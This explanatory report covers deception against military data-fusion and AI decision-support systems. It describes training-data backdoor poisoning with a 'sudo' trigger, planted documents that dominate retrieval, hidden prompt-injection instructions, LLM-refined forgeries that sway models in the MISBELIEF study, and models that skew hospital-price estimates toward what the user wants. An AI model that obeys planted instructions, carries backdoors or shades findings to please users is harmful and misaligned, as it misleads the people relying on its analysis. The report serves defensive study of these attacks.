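Here Uᵢ is the attacker's expected gain from target i, and λ measures how carefully attackers choose. At λ = 0 they pick at random, and at very high λ they always pick the best target. The defender estimates λ by finding the value at which the model's predicted attacks have the same average expected gain as the recorded attacks. Red can therefore lower the estimate by attacking targets with low expected gain.

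In an invented example, Blue has one patrol to guard a large depot and a small one. An attacker gains 6 points from hitting the large depot unguarded, 2 from hitting the small one unguarded, and nothing if the patrol is there. Blue loses whatever the attacker gains. While Blue is learning, the patrol spends 70% of its time at the large depot and 30% at the small one, so an attack gains an average of 1.8 points at the large depot and 1.4 at the small one.

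Ordinary raiders make 50 attacks, 30 of them on the large depot, which corresponds to a λ of about 1. If Red makes ten more attacks, all on the small depot, it gives up 0.4 points per attack, or 4 in total. The record then contains 30 attacks on each depot, so Blue concludes that attackers choose at random.

Blue's best plan against random attackers is to guard the large depot all the time. Red then attacks the small one and gains 2 points each time. If Red had attacked the large depot from the start, Blue would have guarded it 79% of the time, and Red could have gained only about 1.58 points per attack. Red therefore recovers its 4 points by its tenth attack under Blue's new plan. The defender in Kinsey's *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making* (2024) learns for a fairly short time and then keeps its plan for an arbitrarily long time, so nearly all of Red's later attacks would add to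 its net gain.

### Working backwards from a staged record

Butler and colleagues' countermeasure relies on the fact that the deceiver controls only its own attacks. For any true λ among the ordinary attackers, the deceiver can therefore push the defender's estimate only within a certain range. They prove that both ends of this range, and the deceiver's best choice within it, never fall as the true λ rises. This lets the defender work backwards. It guesses a true λ, calculates the estimate a deceiver would have made it learn, compares that with the estimate it actually learned, and adjusts the guess. Two such searches give the lowest and highest true values of λ that could have produced the learned estimate.

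A record as short as 50 attacks can misrepresent the raiders' real habits by chance alone. The defender therefore repeats the searches for several possible chance outcomes and keeps a range of λ wide enough to cover all the answers. It then chooses the patrol plan that does best against the worst λ in that range, while also allowing for a deceiver who will now attack whichever target suits it best.

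In the depot example, Red made at most ten of the 60 attacks, so the ordinary raiders hit the large depot between 20 and 30 times out of 50. Their λ is somewhere between 0 and about 1. (Butler and colleagues' method can narrow the range further, because it assumes that the deceiver made the best use of its attacks.)

| How Blue treats the record | Time spent at the large depot | Loss per Red attack | Loss per ordinary attack | Average loss |
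|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it | 100% | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| Ignores it | 75% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Allows for ten staged attacks | 80% | 1.60 | 1.44 | 1.47 |

Blue does worse if it takes the record at face value than if it has no record. Allowing for deception removes most of the damage, but Blue then does only slightly better than if it ignored the record, at least in this small game.

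Butler and colleagues tested their method on more than 200 randomly generated games for each setting, with 250 honest attacks in each record. They plot the defender's results but give no numbers. As the deceiver's share of the attacks rose, results worsened at an accelerating rate for a defender who believed the record, and much more slowly for one who used the countermeasure. Against the countermeasure, the deceiver gained less as its share rose, because the defender tailored more of its plan to a fully rational attacker.

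That last result depends on the defender knowing the deceiver's share of the attacks, which a real defender would have to guess. The defender also knows what each target is worth to the attackers. The main comparison is with a defender who believes the record, so it does not show how much the method gains over ignoring the record. The deceiver is also assumed to expect a naive defender. Butler and colleagues defend this assumption by citing evidence that people in games seldom reason many steps ahead, but a professional deception staff may be an exception.

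### Poisoned training data and false records

Red can also corrupt the system's data directly. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that AI decision-support systems give militaries a new reason to attack each other's data. The American military, for example, uses the Maven Smart System for many tasks, including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. Such systems depend on both the data developers train them on and the data they analyse in use, and Red can try to corrupt either. This is separate from forging documents for the system to read during a particular analysis.

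Bresnick and Probasco describe a trade-off between a system's usefulness and its exposure to deception. A system generally becomes more useful as it takes in more data, so its owners want to add commercial and public sources to their own sensors and intelligence reports. But Red can publish on the open internet far more easily than it can tamper with a military satellite, and AI now makes synthetic images and forged documents cheap to produce. Bresnick and Probasco recount how the American military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system using signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Such errors can happen without an adversary's involvement, but an adversary who knew which public sources the system used could try to cause one.

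A wrong record can stay in a database for years. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) recounts how an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 and killed 165 people. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated targeting data in a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. Nobody had planted the record, so the case is not evidence of poisoning, but it shows that a false record can pass through every later stage unchecked. Santoro points out that a human operator using the same database would have reached the same conclusion. A planted record of this kind would therefore work whether or not Blue used AI.

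A joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic found that poisoning a model does not require corrupting a large share of its training data. According to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case the trigger was the word "sudo", a computer command, and it made the model produce gibberish.

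If the required number of poisoned documents stays at 250, poisoning becomes relatively easier as training sets grow. Those documents would be one in 40,000 in a set of ten million, and one in four million in a set of a billion. Inspecting a random sample would almost certainly miss them. Ordinary accuracy tests would also miss the backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger.

ExecutiveGov says the finding holds for a model "of any size", but tests on particular models can't establish that. The experiment also planted a conspicuous fault, since Blue would notice gibberish and know something was wrong. Red would rather have a model that quietly labelled lorries with a certain marking as civilian. The gibberish test doesn't show whether teaching a model that exception, without disturbing its other answers, would take more documents or fewer. Red could easily supply the trigger, since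 it chooses what to paint on its lorries and what to say on its radios.

The Pentagon now offers its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and there are already attempts to influence such models through public text. ExecutiveGov cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that has tried to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. It also cites a follow-up study that found popular chatbots using the network's sites as sources. The chatbots may have found those sites through live search, so the citations do not prove that the network altered any model's training.

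Kinsey distinguishes attacks on a model's predictions from attacks on the decisions that people or programs make with them. If Red corrupts one record in a system that classifies 10,000 buildings, the system can be 99.99% accurate and Blue can still send its reserve to the wrong place. Rechecking the few records a decision depends on, as Heuer advised, is therefore a better defence than measuring overall accuracy.

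### Opponents who model the observer

Red's attacks on the small depot worked because Red understood how Blue learns, while Blue did not consider that an attacker might think about this. Psychologists use "depth of mentalising" for the number of steps an agent can take in reasoning about what another agent thinks. An agent at level −1 reacts to events without modelling the other side. An agent at level 0 assumes its opponent is at level −1, an agent at level 1 assumes its opponent is at level 0, and so on.

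In these models, an agent cannot correctly represent an opponent deeper than itself, because that opponent's reasoning includes a complete model of the agent. Adding a level still leaves the agent exposed to an opponent one level deeper, and each level requires more computation. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a way for the shallower agent to protect itself without understanding the deception.

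The main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, neither gets anything.

The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two start low and raise their offers after a refusal, but one insists on keeping at least half of the money, while the other will settle for a tenth. Refusing a low offer makes sense against these two because they respond with a better one. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

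A level-1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the two bargaining types are very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on how much it insisted on keeping.

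Bayes' rule doesn't correct the receiver's mistake. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the 11 possible offers, so no single offer counts against the random type, and a run of low offers is as probable as any other sequence of the same length. The receiver compares three wrong explanations and settles on the random type, which can accommodate any sequence of offers.

### Checking whether any explanation fits

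Alon and colleagues give the receiver an alarm that tests whether each type of sender fits the evidence at all. It runs two checks after every round.

The first is based on behaviour. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type and compresses each sequence with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones, so a long run of identical low offers stands out from the sequences a random sender would produce.

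The second check uses the receiver's own reward. The receiver simulates how much it should have earned by now against each type of sender, then checks whether its actual total falls within the normal range. Suppose a sender offers 0.6 once and then 0.1 eleven times. A receiver who accepts everything ends with 1.7 units. It would expect 6 from a random sender, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so its total is almost four standard deviations too low.

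The receiver rules out any type that fails either check for the rest of the game. When no types are left, it stops acting on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every further offer, so neither player earns anything more. The refusal is meant as a deterrent, since a sender that can simulate the receiver can predict it.

With one pair of settings, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. Without the alarm, the receiver earned about 0.1 units a round. Against the sender willing to settle for a tenth, the best settings roughly doubled that. Against the sender that insisted on half, all but the loosest settings left the receiver with less than 0.1, because the alarm soon ended the game. The gap between the players narrowed mainly because the sender lost more. That might satisfy Blue in a war, where it benefits from Red's losses, but not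 a defender who only wants to protect its own side.

### How often the alarm is wrong

The alarm also ends games with senders who really are random. Alon and colleagues found that the chance of this happening during a game was below 50% at the loosest settings and almost 100% at the strictest. Even with loose settings, the receiver's average earnings from a random sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 a round. They call the alarm overly aggressive and compare an oversensitive one to paranoia.

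The design accounts for much of this. At a setting of 0.1, the reward check accepts totals between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulations, so an honest sender fails each check about 20% of the time. At 0.3, it fails about 60% of the time. The receiver repeats the check every round, and one failure is permanent. Half of these failures come from totals that are too high, which a receiver worried only about exploitation could ignore. Alon and colleagues also suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a measure of how well each type fits. In practice, deception is uncommon enough that Blue would need a far stricter standard of proof than these settings provide.

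No single alarm setting worked best against all the senders. The receiver also cannot tune the alarm on examples of the deception it is meant to catch, because by assumption the receiver cannot imagine them.

### A deceiver who meets a deeper opponent

The second test is a zero-sum game of 12 rounds. One of two games is chosen at random at the start, and the row player may know which. The column player is never told and has to infer it from the row player's moves, because neither player sees any rewards until the end. The table shows what the row player gains and the column player loses.

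| Game and row | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, an informed row player that does not think about its opponent prefers the top row, which has the higher average. A level-0 column player sees this, infers game 1 and picks the middle column, where it loses nothing. A level-1 row player therefore opens with the bottom row. The column player then infers game 2 and picks the left column, where it loses 4 points. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points, and the largest possible gap in one round is 8.

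A level-2 column player expects this bluff and picks the right column, gaining 2 points a round while the row player loses 2. The bluffing row player doesn't understand what is happening. Alon and colleagues tested the alarm in this pairing. Because rewards were hidden, only the behaviour check could work. It fired because none of the column players that the row player could model would keep choosing the right column. The row player then switched to the row with the better worst case, which is the top row in game 1. The column player's best reply was the middle column, and the gap between their scores fell from 4 points a round to zero.

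The zero-sum result therefore shows that the alarm protected a deceiver from a cleverer victim, but not that it would have helped the column player who was losing by 7 points.

### Can Red stay below the alarm?

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the alarm works. In the ultimatum game, the senders responded by varying their offers and raising the average. They kept up the pretence until it no longer benefited them, then set off the alarm. A deceiver can therefore learn to avoid detection, but it gains less by doing so. To pass a final reward check set at the 10th percentile, a sender posing as random would have to pay the receiver about 4.6 units over 12 rounds, instead of the 1.7 in the earlier example. It could then take only 1.4 units more than the receiver expected, instead of 4.3.

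The same kind of check would help at the depots. Once Blue guards the large depot all the time, about 90% of attacks will fall on the small one, because even the ordinary raiders mostly avoid the patrol. Blue's model predicts 50%. After 20 attacks, Blue would expect about ten on the small depot but see about 18. If the model were right, 18 or more would occur only about once in 5,000 trials. By then Red would have made three or four of those attacks and recovered less than half of what it spent on the deception. Staging a habit benefits Red if Blue learns once and never checks again, so Blue can remove much of the incentive by continuing to compare its predictions with results.

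Neither check offers much protection when Red needs to succeed only once. If Red conditions Blue with harmless exercises, as happened before the Yom Kippur War, Blue's "reward" is the same as in any other year until the attack begins. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect imitation is undetectable and that an opponent may behave well until a last-minute betrayal. Their alarm limits prolonged exploitation, because the deceiver must repeatedly depart from the imitation to benefit from it.

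Red can exploit an alarm it can predict. Alon and colleagues note that an opponent that reasons more deeply can work out when the alarm will fire and plan around it. A sender who sets it off early loses a lot in the ultimatum game, but Red may lose little by doing so in a war. If Blue has correctly concluded that the attack will come on the right, Red can behave so strangely that Blue stops trusting its estimate and spreads its reserve across both roads.

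## Language models that read planted reports

In most of the methods described so far, people can inspect the numbers behind an estimate, such as the prior odds, the likelihood ratios and the assumed rate of deception. Some analysts now ask a language model what conclusions their reports support together. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It can summarise 50 patrol reports in seconds without writing down a likelihood ratio for any of them.

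Such a system usually has more documents than the model can read at once. It first searches the collection for passages that resemble the analyst's question, then adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer based on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Red can exploit the search step by planting documents that closely match the wording of a question Blue is likely to ask. If Blue has 5,000 reports and the search returns the best ten passages, ten planted documents would make up only 0.2% of the collection but could supply all ten passages.

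The model must judge how much weight to give each passage from little more than the text itself. It tends to give more weight to specific, fluent passages that fit the rest than to vague or odd ones. This works well enough with honest sources, because people who saw something can usually give details, but Red can easily invent details. The input also often doesn't show which passages share an origin, so the model may count one observation several times.

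Red can also hide an instruction to the model in a document, such as an order to ignore every report from the right road. This is called prompt injection. Blue can search for instructions in documents that should not contain any, but a well-written false report is much harder to filter out.

### Forgeries that improve with criticism

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far well-written false evidence can sway a language model. They built a test set of 4,800 false claims, called MISBELIEF, from 1,600 news articles on eight subjects, including health, sport and politics. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote three claims for each article. The easy claim contained obvious errors, the medium one mixed true and false details, and the hard one stayed close to the article but distorted it.

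GPT-4.1 also produced the evidence, by playing three roles:

1. A planner wrote three social media comments that implied the claim was true without directly supporting it.
2. A reviewer judged whether each comment seemed authentic and explained why.
3. A refiner rewrote the comment to deal with the reviewer's objections while still supporting the claim.

For up to five rounds, the reviewer raised objections and the refiner invented details to answer them. One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America. The planner's comment expressed surprise that eclipses could do this, and the reviewer objected that it gave no source. The next version cited experts on "a major Latin American television network", and the reviewer objected that it named neither the network nor the experts. After three rounds, the evidence described interviews with local astronomers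 on Televisión Nacional de Chile, and the reviewer found that it appeared authentic.

Wan and colleagues then showed the claims and evidence to other models and asked them to rate each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). The table gives the average scores for the hard claims. In the last column, any score above 3 counts as accepting the claim.

| Model | No evidence | First drafts | After three rounds | False claims accepted after three rounds |
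|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 80% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 83% |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 71% |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 | 45% |

Scores rose by an average of 93.0% across all seven rows and all three levels of difficulty. The share of claims accepted is a clearer measure, because a percentage rise is hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5 accepted about 5% of the hard claims when it saw no evidence and 74% after three rounds of rewriting.

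The first drafts had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. One round of rewriting raised its score on the hard claims from 1.72 to 3.57. Over three rounds, the average piece of evidence grew from 23 words to 51. The share that included a date or time rose from 4% to 44%, and the share that named one of five well-known news organisations rose from under 1% to 27%. These changes happened together, so the experiment does not show which made the evidence persuasive. Red may not need much evidence, because a single rewritten piece raised GPT-5's scores by 85%.

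The method also worked on false claims that people had actually spread. Wan and colleagues took 250 such claims from existing collections of misinformation, and three rounds of rewriting raised GPT-5's average score from 1.65 to 3.02.

Qwen-turbo appears twice in the table, so the table covers six models. GPT-5 was the newest, and OpenAI has since released more capable models, so these figures describe an earlier generation.

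### Would true evidence have done the same?

Wan and colleagues tested only false claims. They also asked each model for its belief "based on the provided evidence", and the models could otherwise draw only on their training. A careful person in that position would also become more confident after reading that a national broadcaster had interviewed astronomers. Two misinformation experts rated 200 pieces of the evidence without looking anything up and judged 89.5% at least moderately credible.

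The more common forgery is, the less a reader should believe such evidence. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a report like the one about the astronomers would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 12, and the report raises the probability to 57%. If forgers are so active that the report would appear 30% of the time for a false claim, the ratio is 2, and the probability rises only to 18%. The experiment shows that Red can produce convincing evidence with little effort. It does not show how much of the models' response was gullibility, because nobody told the models how common forgery was.

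Wan and colleagues also argue that more advanced models are no more robust, and that larger ones can be less so. Their scores only partly support this. GPT-5's scores rose by a larger percentage than those of the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, but they started and ended lower. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with higher scores than the 32-billion one, but it had also started higher, and on the hard claims the evidence shifted its score by less (1.29 points, compared with 1.79).

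The effect of reasoning is clearer. The evidence raised Qwen-turbo's score on the hard claims by 2.02 points when the model reasoned step by step before answering and by 1.27 points when it did not, from almost the same starting level. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model gives a coherent argument more weight than its existing knowledge. It might instead give more weight to any evidence, true or false. A test that included true claims could distinguish these explanations.

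### From false belief to bad advice

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the forgeries changed the models' advice. They chose 800 cases in which GPT-5 had first rejected a claim, then accepted it after seeing the forged evidence. For each case, they wrote a practical question, like whether to get vaccinated, and compared GPT-5's advice before and after it saw the forgeries. The advice changed in 29% of cases, often from something cautious, such as waiting for confirmation, to something riskier. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figure was 38%.

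The 29% applies only to cases in which GPT-5 had already accepted the forgery's false claim. It includes every answer that changed, so the share that became riskier may be lower. GPT-5 itself judged whether two answers differed. In the other 71% of cases, its advice stayed much the same, and military planners would count most of those as failed deceptions.

### Warnings about intent

Because the evidence is hard to disprove from the text alone, Wan and colleagues propose examining its purpose. In their defence, Deceptive Intent Shielding, a second model reads the claim and the evidence and explains how the evidence might change what people believe. If the evidence implies that the claim is true, the second model adds a warning, which the first model reads before the evidence.

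The warnings helped in every combination of models they tested. The table shows GPT-5's results on the hard claims after three rounds of rewriting.

| Model that wrote the warnings | GPT-5's average score | False claims GPT-5 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.91 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.51 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 3.37 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.81 | 64% |

GPT-4.1 did best, but it had also written the forgeries, and Blue will seldom be able to check Red's forgeries with the model that wrote them. The result for GPT-5 is more encouraging because, without help from another model, GPT-5 resisted more of the forgeries when it first had to consider what the evidence was meant to achieve.

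This defence can also flag honest evidence, which supports claims too. A patrol's truthful report of lorries on the left road implies an attack on the left, so it meets the stated condition for a warning. Wan and colleagues argue that intent is detectable because GPT-5 classified about 99% of the forged evidence as supporting the claim. It would presumably classify honest supporting evidence the same way just as often. If every supporting report gets a warning, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence of deception.

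The warnings may be more selective in practice. One forgery contained the claim that X-rays of a portrait showed Bonnie Prince Charlie in a dress, and the model warned that no reputable source had reported such a finding. It could give this warning because it had some information about the subject, but it would have much less about lorries that had arrived that morning.

The experiment included no true claims, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate. GPT-4.1's warnings raised the share of hard claims that GPT-5 rejected by 38.8 percentage points. If 50 of every 1,000 reports are planted, a similar increase would stop GPT-5 from accepting about 19 of them. The warnings would cause more mistakes than they prevented if they also made GPT-5 reject more than 19 of the 950 honest reports, or about 2%.

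| Share of reports that are planted | Honest reports the warnings can spoil before they do net harm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 39% |

These limits assume that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. If believing a planted report harms Blue ten times as much as rejecting a genuine one, the limit at a 5% deception rate rises to about 20%. Even then, Blue should not rely on the warnings until somebody has measured their effect on genuine reports.

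### Pressure from the person asking

A model's answer can also depend on what the person asking seems to want. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models invented price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. In the data, the mergers had raised prices by roughly 7% to 10% in three departments by the end of the period and not at all in the other three, an average of about 4% across all six.

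Each model analysed the same data under three instructions. The neutral one asked it to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that" and continued with either the claim that hospitals raise prices or the claim that they do not. Allen and Peterson repeated each combination 30 times, or 15 for Google's Gemini models, which cost more to run.

Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models under the neutral instruction, but all four reported a much smaller effect when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and stability trade off, perhaps because a more capable model can find more ways to analyse the data and can better infer what the user wants. They argue that the user's instruction does not justify the change, because a model can present its findings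 sympathetically without altering the estimate, just as a calculator should not change its answer because the user hopes for a different one.

The evidence that these models shift their estimates is stronger than the evidence that they shift more than weaker models do. Allen and Peterson measure stability by dividing the change in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate. Suppose an accurate model lowers its estimate from 2% to 0.5%, while an inaccurate one goes from 20% to 17%. The inaccurate model moved twice as many percentage points, but it scores as more stable because its estimate fell by only 15% of its original value, compared with 75% for the accurate one. The ratio also becomes erratic in the three departments with no real effect, because an accurate model's neutral estimate there is close to zero.

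They also marked each analysis out of nine for its methods and results, which avoids the division. The strongest models again lost the most marks under pressure, although they also had the most to lose. Newer models have since replaced the ones that scored highest on this test.

Nobody planted false evidence in this experiment, but the result matters for deception because Red often aims to reinforce what Blue already expects. Suppose Blue has two reports of "left" and one of "right" from the observers on the two roads, and one of the "left" reports is a forgery. If Blue treats all three as honest and independent, the probability of a left attack is 0.80. A commander who expects an attack on the left then asks the model to show that one is coming. Because of that wording, the model leaves out the honest "right" report, and the two remaining reports give a probability of 0.94.

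Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. If the answers differ, something other than the evidence is affecting them. Blue can easily run this test on a language model, using a new session for each form so that the earlier ones don't affect the answer. But if the planted reports are in the input every time, the model may give the same wrong answer to all three.

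### Intelligence systems tested without an opponent

Open-source intelligence is drawn from publicly or commercially available information, such as news, social media and company records. It suits language models because there is far more text than people can read, but it also exposes them to deception because Red can publish text too. In July 2026, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues) reviewed 74 studies of AI used for this work.

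Some of these systems are agents, in which the model chooses a search or another tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. A planted page can therefore influence where an agent looks as well as what it concludes. For example, a forged post might mention a brigade headquarters in a village by the left-hand road. An agent that reads the post searches for the brigade and the village together, finds four more pages that Red wrote to match, and might never search the right-hand road.

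In their review, Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested the agents only under benign conditions, although other studies had documented threats such as false entries in the databases these systems use. Most of the research dealt with collecting and analysing information, and far less with verifying it, although verification is the stage where Blue would have to catch a planted report.

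The studies also contain little evidence about errors that nobody planted. More than 20 of them raised concerns about hallucination, in which a model makes up false statements. Only one measured how often this happened across a whole open-source intelligence system, and it found a rate of 4% in favourable conditions that other researchers could not reproduce. Blue therefore has no reliable baseline of ordinary errors for judging whether an unusual number of false statements points to deception.

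The choice of test also affects how capable the models appear. In one study in the review, GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 91% of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions correctly, while human experts averaged 72%. Another study gave models the everyday work of threat analysts, such as sorting incoming material, searching for context and writing a report. None of the models described complex attackers or wrote reports to an acceptable standard.

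Palmieri and colleagues chose the 74 studies partly by expert judgement and say another search might produce a different but overlapping set. Their findings describe those studies and may miss tests that governments or companies have kept private. They recommend that language models help with collection and sorting while human analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting.

### A false report with no deceiver

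The near-boarding of a Chinese ship by American forces in 2026, mentioned earlier, shows how a false claim can gain authority without an opponent's help. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes it in detail.

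The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and circulated it. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely and found the error. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The standard format makes a report more credible because readers assume that an analyst has checked its contents. Suppose 90% of the claims in properly checked reports are true, but only 50% of unchecked chatbot findings are. If AI puts unchecked findings into the same format until they make up a third of all reports, the share of true claims falls to 77%. Readers who rely on the format will still assume 90%, and they cannot tell which reports are unchecked.

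MISBELIEF's refiner also made weak claims look well supported, but by inventing details. In the ship case, a change of format alone may have had the same effect. Red could exploit such a process by planting one misleading line in a cargo manifest and letting Blue's own software turn it into an official report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites officials as saying that the US government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information.

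### Tracing claims to their source

The coverage of the ship also shows why a reader should trace reports to their origin. Ynetnews, Hindustan Times and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) all took the story from CNN, so they count as one source. CNN relied on four anonymous people. Ynetnews says four sources described armed personnel preparing to board, while Hindustan Times says two did. A language model that read only these retellings could not determine which number was right.

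A fusion system can do this tracing if it records who or what made each observation, when, and who handled it afterward. The language model extracts claims from the documents and tags each one with the identifier of the original observation. An ordinary program, which is not influenced by fluent writing, then groups the claims by origin and counts each group once. Every sentence in the final summary links to the observations behind it, so a commander can see, for example, that "three reports confirm an attack on the left" rests on one photograph.

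Good evidence shows that models need this help. Bara's experiment with company memos showed the damage from ignoring shared origins, and his proof about identical reports means a better language model cannot solve the problem by reading more carefully. Neither result shows how well tracing works when an opponent forges the records.

Tracing is most useful against copies and invented citations. It would expose the eclipse forgery as soon as somebody asked Televisión Nacional de Chile for the interview. It doesn't help against a decoy that three honest patrols see for themselves, because their reports have separate origins. A forger can also cite a source nobody can check, such as an unnamed officer. Blue can give little weight to claims it cannot trace, but it will then also discount honest informants who have good reason to stay anonymous.

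### Checking separately

A check is most useful when it uses information that the planted report could not have affected. Suppose Blue looks up the broadcast or document that a report cites, and the search fails for 95% of forged citations and for 10% of genuine ones because archives are incomplete. If 5% of reports are forged, a failed search raises the probability of forgery to 33%, and a successful one lowers it to 0.3%. A failed search justifies investigating the report but not discarding it, since two thirds of the reports with failed searches are genuine.

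Asking several language models to read the same documents is a much weaker check. The models in Wan and colleagues' test came from three developers, and most of them accepted most of the hard claims after three rounds of rewriting. If each of three models has a 75% chance of accepting a forgery and they err independently, a majority vote accepts it 84% of the time. Voting improves on a single model only when each model is right more often than not, and a good forgery makes each one wrong more often than not. If the same features of the text fool all three, the vote is no better than one model.

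A second reader should therefore start from the original observations, without seeing the first summary. For the ship, that meant going back to the manifest and asking somebody who knew the materials what the entry described. This takes time, so Blue cannot check every sentence in every summary, but it can check the few claims on which a decision depends and require that check before aircraft take off.

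## Testing fusion systems against opponents who adapt

Before Blue relies on a fusion system, whether a tracking filter or a language model, it needs to know how well the system copes with deception. A real opponent can choose its next deception after seeing how the system handled the last one. Measuring the system's accuracy on a fixed set of past cases, some of them deceptions, doesn't test how well it handles an opponent who adapts in this way.

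### Why a fixed set of cases misleads

Suppose Red attacks equally often on each of the two roads from the earlier example, and Blue has a single observer, whose report is right 80% of the time if Red doesn't tamper with it. Blue can place its reserve on only one road, and the reserve stops any attack there. The table shows the share of attacks Blue would stop under each of four simple rules. In the last column, Red knows Blue's rule and controls what the report says, but cannot predict a coin toss.

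| Blue's rule | Red leaves the report alone | Red always plants a false report | Red knows the rule and dictates the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the report | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the report half the time, otherwise toss a coin | 65% | 25% | 25% |
| Do the opposite of the report | 20% | 100% | 0% |

Suppose Blue tests these rules on 100 recorded attacks. If Red planted false reports in ten of them, following the report stops 72 attacks and looks best. If Red planted false reports in 60 of them, doing the opposite stops 68 and looks best. Once Red knows which rule Blue has adopted, that rule stops no attacks. If Blue does the opposite of what the report suggests, for example, Red only has to send true reports.

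A method's exploitability is its loss against an opponent who knows the method and picks the most damaging reply. Following the report has an exploitability of 100%, because Red can get every attack through, while tossing a coin has one of 50%. (Game theorists usually subtract the loss of the best available method, which would make these figures 50 percentage points and zero.) No rule can beat the coin here, because Red can send "left" every time, so that the report gives Blue no information and Blue has to guess.

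The coin toss can be a poor choice despite its low exploitability. If Red cannot reach the observer, then out of every hundred attacks, tossing a coin lets through 30 that Blue could have stopped. Blue needs to know both a method's exploitability and how it performs against honest reports, and it has to judge how much Red can do.

Machine-learning defences have often passed tests against a fixed set of attacks, then failed against new attacks designed specifically for them.

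One response is to train and test against more varied opponents. In *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and How (2021) trained a program to infer whether another party was an adversary, a neutral or a teammate. They used many opponent models so that the program would not learn only one opponent's habits, and it performed well against adversaries absent from its training. This is better evidence than success on familiar cases, but the tests of their checkpoint robot showed that an unfamiliar opponent is not necessarily well informed.

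### Two definitions of a valid system

Kott and Milks give two definitions of validation for a fusion system. Under the first, the system must usually come close to the truth:

P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

Here S is the true situation and S′ is the system's estimate. Blue chooses the largest error it can accept, δ, and how often the system must stay within it, θ. For instance, Blue might require an error of less than 100 metres at least 90% of the time.

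Kott and Milks find this definition unsatisfactory because the error depends partly on the deceiver. A system that is typically off by 60 metres against a clumsy Red and 300 metres against a skilled one would pass the first test and fail the second.

Their second definition compares the system with an accepted standard, such as a human staff or an older fusion system, that receives the same reports:

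P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

S″ is the standard's estimate. If the staff's estimate is off by 80 metres against the clumsy Red and 320 metres against the skilled one, the system's is 20 metres closer both times. Kott and Milks argue that this difference will stay roughly constant whoever the deceiver is, as long as the two estimates stay close to each other.

The assumption that the system's estimates never differ from the staff's by more than 20 metres is a strong one. It means the system can never be more than 20 metres better than the staff. It also rules out deceptions that fool the software but not the people, which Blue would particularly want to find. For example, a staff officer looking at a photograph might notice that a tank has left no tracks in the mud, but a program that receives only the tank's position cannot.

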